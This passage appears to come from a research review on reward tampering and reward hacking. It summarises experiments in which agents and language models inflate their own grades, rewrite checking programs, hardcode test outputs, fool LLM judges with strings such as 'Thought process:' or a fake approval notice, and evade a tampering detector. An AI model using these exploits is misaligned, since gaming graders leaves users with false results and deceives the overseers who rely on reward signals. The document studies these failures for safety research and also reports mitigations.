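The remaining claims are that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not by itself produce systems that mainly pursue their reward signal. One commenter objected that even a simple policy-gradient method may train a network that contains its own planner, and that this planner may pursue reward.

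Turner proposed a test of the third claim. It would fail if someone published a system that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
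- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

A stricter version also requires evidence that the model did not learn the behaviour from stories about misbehaving AI. A researcher could provide it by reproducing the result with a model trained on no text about AI.

The closest published result measures whether models follow their grader's preferences over the user's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. At each stage, they trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described graders that rewarded a compact way of writing loops in code and, for example, a user who preferred the ordinary way. The other set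 reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies wrote compact loops.

The copies sided with the grader more in the late stages than in the early ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the difference stayed small. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether the late-stage model kept the promise than on whether the early-stage model did.

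We would expect this if training strengthens thoughts about the grader, and it counts against the idea that models learn to care only about the task. It does not meet Turner's conditions, because the models did what they believed the grader would reward and did not interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

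Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking, but argues that focusing specifically on reward misses related motives that are at least as plausible. Turner's test can similarly miss behavior that training could reinforce. A system that tampered in 5 percent of its episodes would fall below his 70 percent threshold, but it would still give the algorithm thousands of rewarded examples in a run of 51,200 rollouts.

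### The conditions for protection

Foresight protects against tampering only if several things hold together.

| Condition | How likely it is to hold |
|---|---|
| The agent has foresight before its first rewarded exploit | Plausible for a button out of reach, doubtful for exploits that are common in early rollouts |
| Its goals concern the task and give reward very little weight | Doubtful if graders make regular errors or training is very varied |
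| It can tell when it is in training and what a reward would change | Plausible for some language models, doubtful for a robot that has learned only to clean |
| It judges plans by its present goals | False for a planner that adds up predicted reward, uncertain for agents whose planning emerges in training |
| Refusing a reward preserves its goals | Plausible with continual updates to a value function, doubtful if training selects whole policies |
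| It controls nearly everything it samples | Doubtful over a long run |

Forced exploration makes the last condition harder to meet. But a robot that foresees this exploration can stay several steps away from the button, so that random actions rarely take it there.

Byrnes was glad that an agent might avoid becoming hooked on its own reward, but very unhappy that it might fix its values before they were what its programmers wanted. He did not offer any of this as a way to make AI safe. A robot that had learned to hide dirt under the rug could avoid vacuuming for the same reason that Turner's robot avoids the button, and it would then never receive the reward for cleaning properly. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models fine-tuned to explore too little can prevent reinforcement learning from strengthening a particular behaviour.

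## Experiments where tampering is within easy reach

Exploration, planning and foresight all affect whether an agent ever reaches a button across the room that lets it tamper with its reward. Researchers can remove these factors by making the exploit a single ordinary action, which even an untrained policy will take by chance. The experiment then shows what training does once the agent has sampled the exploit. It can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to find a more distant exploit, because the designer put this one within easy reach.

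### A television in a maze

An early example involved gaming rather than tampering. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for getting there. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

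The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The bonus that had led agents to a distant reward now also encouraged them to switch channels, which did nothing for the task. As with the random display that Viteri and colleagues analysed, the bonus for switching never ran out. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

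*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) called exploration around random distractions an open problem. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared seven kinds of exploration bonus in small grid worlds with a random visual distraction that depended on the agent's actions. With five of them, agents almost stopped completing the tasks. The other two base the whole bonus on disagreement among several learned models. As the models learn that an outcome is random, their predictions converge and the bonus disappears.

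### An action that satisfies every need

The television could give unlimited reward. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards as safer, because they limit how much an agent can gain by exploiting them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bound is enough.

The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid worlds. In the door task, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In the ball task, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. If the agent succeeds at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/T, where T is the step limit. Otherwise it receives 0.

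The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door sets the matching need to zero. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and each step pays an extra reward equal to the fall in drive:

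extra reward = D(before the step) − D(after the step)

D starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75.

The agent has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In the tampering runs, that action became a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step therefore gives the full reward of 0.75. This counts as tampering because it overwrites the numbers the program uses to compute the reward.

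A policy that picks actions at random presses the button on one step in seven, or about 91 times in a 640-step episode. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each batch had 2,048 steps, so the first would already contain about 290 presses, and the agents never had the protection that comes from not sampling an exploit.

Metoyer ran the door task at two rates of need growth, with and without normalisation at each rate. Normalisation rescales the advantages within small batches, much as GRPO does within groups. The table shows how many runs learned to solve the task reliably.

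| Task | Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Door | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Door | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Door | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ball | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, 2 of 80 runs solved the door task with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 ball-task runs to succeed with the button, and none did.

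In the nine door-task runs that failed without a button, the agents had found a different exploit. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer suspected that they formed this habit before finding the goal, and tested the idea by starting agents in the goal room early in training. Ten of 20 still formed the habit, so early experience of the goal did not prevent it.

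### Why solving the task still pays more

An agent that ignores the task might seem to be following its reward, but the arithmetic rules this out. Add up the extra reward over a whole episode. The drive after each step is also the drive before the next one, so every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. The total is

D(start) − D(end)

D is never negative, so the total is at most 0.75. A press only sets D to zero, so the limit holds however many times the agent presses. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds when later rewards count for less.

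An episode that does not solve the task earns no task reward, so its return is at most 0.75. The median shortest route in the door task takes 17 steps, and solving it that quickly earns 0.976 in task reward alone. But the needs grow while the agent walks, which can make the extra reward negative. Metoyer therefore replayed successful routes in 200 layouts of each task. At every growth rate used with the button, the best route on each layout earned at least 1.46, with the agent pressing the button once or twice before solving the task.

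The trained agents earned about 0.7 in the same door-task layouts, less than half of what they could have earned. A planning agent with an accurate model of this world would press the button briefly and then go to the goal. The failure comes from how PPO learns, and someone who analyzed only the agent's incentives would not have predicted it.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer cautions that "PPO learns to tamper" overstates the result. By the end of training, the four groups of door-task agents pressed the button on about 6, 10, 27 and 19 percent of steps, in the order of the table. A random policy would press it on 14 percent, so half the groups pressed less often than that. Their policies also stayed close to random overall, with median entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, where the maximum for seven actions is 1.946. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only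 about one in six. It is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task and that its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps, so the agents' failures were not generally due to never sampling it. Of the 77 runs that reached it and still ended in failure, only seven had partly learned to get there before their success declined. A few sampled rewards may have too little effect to establish a behaviour.

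Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A nearly random agent presses so often that it already collects most of the available relief. The frequent rewards for pressing then set the scale of the normalised advantages, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence.

The design suggests another cause, which is that the button removes the intermediate rewards that made the task easier to learn. Without the button, the agent gets a reward of about 0.25 the first time it picks up the key, which is a step towards the goal. If the agent pressed the button seven steps earlier, the need has grown back to only 0.044 at the slower rate, and the reward for picking up the key is about 0.002.

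This fits the runs without normalisation, where agents trained on the task reward alone also failed in all 20 attempts. It does not fully explain the runs with normalisation, where 11 of 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 succeeded with the extra reward and the button at the slower growth rate. In those runs, agents did worse with an extra reward they could give themselves than with no extra reward.

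### Charging for each press

Metoyer also penalised the agent for every press, using the slower growth rate with normalisation on. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs solved the door task. A penalty of 0.01 raised this to 3, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 each raised it to all 20.

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, a random policy would lose about 9 in a full episode, far more than the 0.75 it could gain from relief. Careless pressing therefore greatly reduces reward from the first batch. With a penalty of 0.01, a random policy would lose only 0.91. Agents trained with that penalty cut their presses to about 27 per episode, losing 0.27, and most still failed.

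With the 0.1 penalty for pressing the button, seven of the 20 agents still pressed it at least once per episode on average, and the group learned more slowly than agents without a button. Metoyer had predicted that only three would solve the task with this penalty. The penalty also requires a program that detects every press, and a designer may not have an equivalent for other kinds of tampering.

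The gap between agents with and without the button is too large to be explained by chance, but it was measured on two small tasks with essentially one configuration of PPO. For example, all the agents received the same small entropy bonus. A different bonus might change the result, since the failed policies stayed so random.

### Language models that set their own grades

Language models can also settle on a nearby source of reward before they find the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned safety test environments into text. Each has a reward the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In a task about watering tomatoes, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 in visible reward but only 3.4 on the hidden score, without any training on the task. When the researchers trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters,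 on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

These models could earn reward from the start, so they settled on what worked before sampling safer behaviour. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and entropy bonuses did not solve the problem.

In an experiment by Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the model could simply write down its own reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. There were three conditions:

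- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and grades itself from 0 to 1, but the external score still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself, and its own grade is the reward.

Here, unlike in Metoyer's grid worlds, tampering is the best policy. A grade of 1 always yields a reward of 1, while an honest grade for imperfect work yields less. Africa and Ting prove that if honest work yields at most r, choosing the top grade is better by at least 1 − r.

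On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, the external score was about 0.20. Once almost every grade is 1, the advantages shrink towards zero, and training stops improving either the grades or the summaries.

Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. The models therefore tended to overrate their summaries even without that incentive, and linking the grade to the reward added about 0.37. Because high grades were already common, REINFORCE had many samples of them to strengthen.

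Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when a task has no clear right answer. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the external score. Inflation can therefore be larger where models score badly, and even good summaries seldom overlap completely with a reference. Tampering did not always replace the task, since Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right.

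The exploit takes longer to appear when a model must mislead an evaluator instead of choosing a number. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model produced solutions and earned reward based on how an evaluator answered questions about them. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the prompts prevented this drop.

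### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The designers added Metoyer's button and the self-assigned grade as special actions, but in *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wanted tampering to arise from the ordinary physics of a simulated world. Their DeepMind platform has no separate channel for reward. A program writes each reward into the world as the distance between two blocks, and the agent learns from the distance it reads back. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block changes the next reading, while moving the other also changes every reading after that.

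In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Kumar and colleagues describe three agents. The first learned from rewards. It went straight to the blocks that carried its feedback and moved them around, ignoring the apples. The second learned by imitating a demonstrator and left the blocks alone, although they carried its feedback too. The third learned from advice about how good each action was and tried to maximise that advice one step at a time. It gathered apples until it came close to a block, then picked the block up.

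In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measured how often such agents tampered. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
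| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives a rough rate for accidents. An agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so an agent that does learn from the blocks can come across tampering during ordinary work.

The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It worked well on an agent trained without it. But an agent trained with a penalty for detected tampering eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Metoyer's penalty, which used a perfect press counter, succeeded.

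Approval of a separately drawn action worked much better. At each step the agent draws two actions from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The update credits the feedback only to the action it asked about. If the cleaning robot presses a button that adds 100 to its feedback while asking about vacuuming, the extra 100 strengthens vacuuming rather than pressing the button. Because the robot draws the two actions independently, such errors favour no action on average.

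Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that shifts the feedback for every action by the same amount. Tampering that the agent samples then gets no extra reinforcement from the reward it produces. However, the method needs a supervisor who can judge actions well, and in the experiment the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards.

The 78 percent figure is an average over three runs, which varied by about 20 percentage points. It also depends on where the researchers put the blocks. Agents could solve the tasks without learning that the blocks moved, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance in several experiments. The figure therefore should not be used as an estimate for an agent whose reward process is far from where it works.

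They expect tampering to be easier to reach in many real applications. A personal assistant, for example, has to talk to the people whose ratings it learns from. Larger actions can also make tampering easier to reach. If an agent gives instructions to a lower-level controller, one instruction can set off a long sequence of movements. If one instruction covered the whole five-step route to the button, the chance per attempt under the earlier epsilon-greedy settings would rise from 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 70.

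## Experiments that vary how often a language model produces an exploit

In the experiments with buttons and self-assigned grades, the agents sampled the exploit from the start. Researchers can test the training-run claim more directly by changing how often a model produces an exploit while keeping the exploit's reward the same. If the claim holds, an exploit that the model almost never produces should stay rare even if the grader readily rewards it, but should become more common once the model produces it often enough. Language models suit this test because a little fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example texts, can make a behaviour more common before reinforcement learning begins.

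### Judges that accept nonsense

When a program cannot check an answer reliably, developers often have a second language model, the judge, compare it with a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge with 72 billion parameters accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer to about two-thirds of the questions in two test sets. They had noticed the flaw when a model they were training with rewards from this judge stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers of that kind.

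Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a similar collapse. After about 450 training steps, their 7-billion-parameter model began answering mathematics problems with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, although they had not trained it on examples of either trick. The judge, a small model they had fine-tuned for grading, marked these answers correct. This is specification gaming, because the model fooled the judge without altering it.

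Before it was fine-tuned, the same judge also accepted many nonsense answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, yet their model never learned to exploit it. They suspected the model was too weak. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested another explanation, that an exploit spreads only if the model produces it often enough and the judge accepts it often enough.

They collected 14 exploits, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Besides "{" and "Thought process:", these include random characters, a fake system notice ordering the judge to approve, and a claim that the answer follows from "the following theorems", with no theorems after it. For each of seven judges, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted each exploit. They also estimated the starting model's propensity for each exploit from 4,000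 sampled responses. Multiplying the two gives the exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × propensity × share of problems on which the judge accepts the exploit

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using GRPO for 300 steps. In each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, 256 in all. A program also checked the answers, but the judge's verdict was the only reward.

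### Training with and without added exploits

Before any fine-tuning, the model wrote 174,760 responses, and only 19 of them were exploits from the list. At that rate, one exploit appears about every 36 training steps, so even a judge that accepted every exploit would reward fewer than 0.03 per step.

In three control runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its own correct answers, then trained it against the judge that was easiest to fool. No exploit spread in 300 steps. In a further run, they trained the model against the judge that Huang and colleagues' model had learned to fool. It produced five exploits in 76,800 responses, and none spread.

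The model sampled a few exploits in this last run, so the run does not quite meet the condition of the training-run claim. The result goes slightly further, because even those few samples had no detectable effect. Each update changed the model far less than a single press changed the robot in the bandit example, so an exploit had to be rewarded many times before it became common.

Lyu and colleagues made the models more likely to produce exploits by replacing some of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models so that each exploit appeared once at each percentage. A judge accepts the exploit "{" equally often whatever its percentage, so this design separates the effect of how often a model produces an exploit from the effect of how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

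They counted an exploit as established when its share of test answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. By then, each exploit in the main runs had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The table shows how long it would take for an exploit to be rewarded 300 times if its rate never changed. The calculation uses the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, which accepts "{" on 63 percent of problems, and assumes that the model's propensity equals the dose.

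| Exploit | Propensity | Accepted | Rewards per step | Steps to 300 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "{", high dose | 4% | 63% | 6.5 | 47 |
| "{", middle dose | 1.2% | 63% | 1.9 | 155 |
| "{", low dose | 0.3% | 63% | 0.48 | 620 |
| All 14 exploits, none added | 0.011% | 100% (assumed) | 0.028 | 10,800 |

In real runs, the exploit rate rises as training reinforces the exploit. The first exploit to become established in a run collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times its starting rate, on average. The last row therefore roughly explains why nothing happened in 300 steps, but it is a poor forecast for 10,000 steps. Huang and colleagues' larger model began to exploit its judge after about 450 steps without any added examples, so larger models in longer runs may not have the same protection.

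The 36 main runs consisted of the three controls, 24 core runs with four judges, and nine runs with three judges that Lyu and colleagues had held back to check their predictions. In the core runs, exploits became established in none of 112 opportunities at the low dose, two of 112 at the middle dose, and seven of 112 at the high dose. A test of the dose effect narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because only four of the 14 exploits were involved. The order in which exploits spread is stronger evidence.

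### Which exploit spreads first

An exploit became established in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to become established had the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the exploit that the model produced most often came first in only two. In five runs, the first exploit ranked highest on neither measure but had the highest product of the two.

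Exposure also predicted how quickly an exploit became established, with twice the exposure roughly halving the time. On hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 runs in which some exploit started with at least 1.92 expected rewards per step, and in none of the eight runs below that level. The 1.92 level is unlikely to be a natural threshold, because it depends on the length of the runs. Under Lyu and colleagues' timing formula, an exploit with an exposure of 0.5 would need about 575 steps, nearly twice as many as they ran.

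Exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would be likely to let through by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two exploits that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors gave opposite predictions.

In one of these runs, the model claimed in 2.1 percent of responses that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61 percent of problems. The empty appeal to theorems appeared in 0.6 percent of responses, and the judge accepted it on 90 percent of problems. The claim about algorithms had an exposure of 3.3, compared with 1.35 for the appeal to theorems, and it spread first. In another run, the model produced the fake system notice more often than the appeal to theorems,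 but the judge accepted the notice only a third as often, and the appeal to theorems spread first. In all six runs, the exploit with the highest exposure spread first, and it became established within the time range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training.

They also repeated four of the main runs with a program blocking one exploit, as if a developer had fixed one flaw in the judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. When they blocked the exploit that had originally come first, another emerged only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

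The same measurements help explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their fine-tuned judge accepts "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original version, and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, compared with 37. With the same starting model and the same hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' model learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one run. Yet the fine-tuned judge graded ordinary answers more accurately, at 98 percent compared with 93.

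The judge's errors alone also help predict whether an exploit spreads at all. If you compare an exploit that became established in the core runs with one that did not, the established exploit has the higher exposure 97 percent of the time, and the judge accepts it more often 94 percent of the time. But both measures require a list of exploits to test, so an audit would miss any trick a larger model might find outside the 14 known kinds.

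### How much a rewarded sample is worth

Exploits spread only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both kinds of problem, but exploits faced more competition from honest answers on the easy ones.

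In the first ten steps, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19 to 23 percent of all responses on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. Under GRPO, a rewarded response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. The gain from an exploit also depends on how often the judge rejects it. If a judge accepts "{" 63 percent of the time and the average response 64 percent of the time, producing "{" brings no gain on average. On a hard problem, where the judge might accept the average response 21 percent of the time, the same 63 percent acceptance rate would be far above the group's average.

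This comparison also explains why the first exploit does not always last. In two runs, the model at first produced "{" more often than "Thought process:", so "{" spread first, but the judge accepted "{" on 69 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 percent. Once "{" filled most groups, the average response succeeded about as often as "{" did, so "{" no longer had an advantage. "Thought process:" still did better than average, and it had replaced "{" by the end of both runs.

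A similar takeover happened in one of the two runs with the boast about algorithms and the appeal to theorems. In the other run, the model had stopped producing the appeal to theorems by the time the boast dominated. The boast remained dominant until the end, although the judge would have accepted the appeal far more often than the boast. This illustrates the training-run claim in the later part of a run, after the model had stopped sampling a more rewarding exploit.

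An exploit can also spread because it appears in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's quality score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer or using particular words. They ran eight combinations of feature and task. The model began to exploit the bonus in six of them, between step 68 and step 478. It never did in the other two, and Wang and colleagues think this is because those features are rare in answers to those tasks.

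In the six runs, features that tended to appear in good answers early in training generally spread sooner. A feature about equally common in good and bad answers took hold at step 68, and one with roughly half the odds of appearing in good answers as in bad ones took hold at step 460. Rewards for quality can therefore make an exploit more common before its own bonus has had much effect. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the features.

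### A few demonstrations of tampering

Lyu and colleagues added their exploits deliberately, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) the exploits entered the training data by accident. They are also a form of tampering rather than gaming. The task is a number puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for its solution, and a second file with the program that checks the solution. It can rewrite both files. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, its reward depends only on whether the check passes. The model can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or make the checking program approve everything. A separate program, hidden from the model, checks whether it solved the original puzzle.

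Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under reinforcement learning alone, two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

Next, before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the check. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, so about 1.2 percent of these solutions, fewer than 200, demonstrated tampering.

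The fine-tuned models still almost never tampered at first. Within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several were tampering regularly, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually tampered on 96 percent of puzzles. With 256 rollouts per step, a tampering rate of 0.5 percent would produce more than one tampering episode per step on average, so a rate that looks like zero on a graph can be enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce the behavior.

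The most convincing comparison repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but without the tampering demonstrations. Tampering stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The opportunity to tamper and the reward for it were the same in both runs.

Not every model responded this way. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever tampered even after seeing the demonstrations, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, had tampering rates below 20 percent. These low rates depended partly on how much tampering the training data contained. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, with tampering in 5, 10 or 20 percent of the examples. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a tampering rate of about 80 percent at all three proportions, though more slowly at 5 percent.

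Qwen2.5-3B's tampering rate levelled off at about 19 percent when 5 percent of its training examples showed tampering. This is odd because the instruction-tuned version had reached about 60 percent under reinforcement learning alone. One possible reason is that the other 95 percent of the examples taught the model to solve the puzzles, so tampering could add less reward. Khalifa and colleagues did not design the two experiments for this comparison, but the explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' results on easy problems.

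The demonstrations may also have determined how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checking program with one that approved everything, as o4-mini had done in its demonstrations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without demonstrations, always changed the target instead of the checking program. For the puzzle with a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and rewrote the target as 175. The two models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not fully explain the difference.

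### From one exploit to another

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with a few of the tests visible. They measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that share rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent after reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3 to 38 percent. Qwen3-8B was still at 3 percent after fine-tuning and rose to 17 percent only after reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the final rates were 10 to 14 percent.

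The models usually wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their code instead of repeating the exploit from training. One solution to a problem about sums of squares returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning had therefore made an exploit more common in a task that was not part of training. The percentages are approximate because a language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

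This is evidence for the training-run claim and against the safety claim. Without the tampering demonstrations, the same reward did not teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tamper. But once training had rewarded one kind of cheating, models also cheated in ways it had not rewarded. Penalising cheating on one task can also reduce it on another. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised tampering during training on the puzzles, the largest penalty reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent.

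### Knowing about an exploit

A language model can learn that an exploit exists without becoming more likely to use it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing three ways to cheat a coding test. One was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run. The models learned these facts, but in most cases they were no more likely to cheat than before unless the prompt gave some encouragement.

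During the reinforcement learning that followed, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, but the GPT-OSS models did not in either of theirs. Even the Olmo models learned to cheat only after Golechha and colleagues used larger GRPO groups and a looser limit on each update. In another set of runs, all four models were trained on the documents and also given a prompt that described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, and all four learned to cheat.

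These results are relevant to the concern that an agent might plan an act it has never tried. The models had learned enough from text to plan the exploit, but two of them produced it too rarely for training to reinforce it. Describing the exploit in the prompt made them produce it often enough, just as a hint can lead a model to try an approach to a mathematics problem that it would otherwise rarely use.

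EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar pattern on about 750 coding problems containing 26 kinds of exploit. Two Qwen3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned other models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each did so in about 35 percent of cases. When not asked, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

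How readily a model uses an exploit seems to depend at least as much on the kind of exploit and how the model learned about it as on the model's family. GPT-OSS resisted exploiting in Golechha and colleagues' experiment but took up the exploit easily in EleutherAI's. Qwen3-8B resisted in EleutherAI's experiment but came to use an exploit often in Khalifa and colleagues'.

### Different training recipes

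*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a simple test of how a model's propensity to produce an exploit affects how soon the exploit takes over. Researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each training step used 128 responses.

| Rewarded word | Responses containing it before training | Expected number per step | Steps until half the responses contained it |
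|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 |

By step 100, "Tuesday" was in 47.7 percent of responses, and its share was still rising. The experiment shows that 0.2 samples per step can be enough for training to amplify an exploit. That is about a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, though Prime Intellect used a much higher learning rate, or step size, which may account for some of the difference. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, but this goes well beyond the rates tested. All the starting percentages are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single response. With the same number of responses per step, a word with a propensity of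 one in a million would take about 7,800 steps to appear once, on average.

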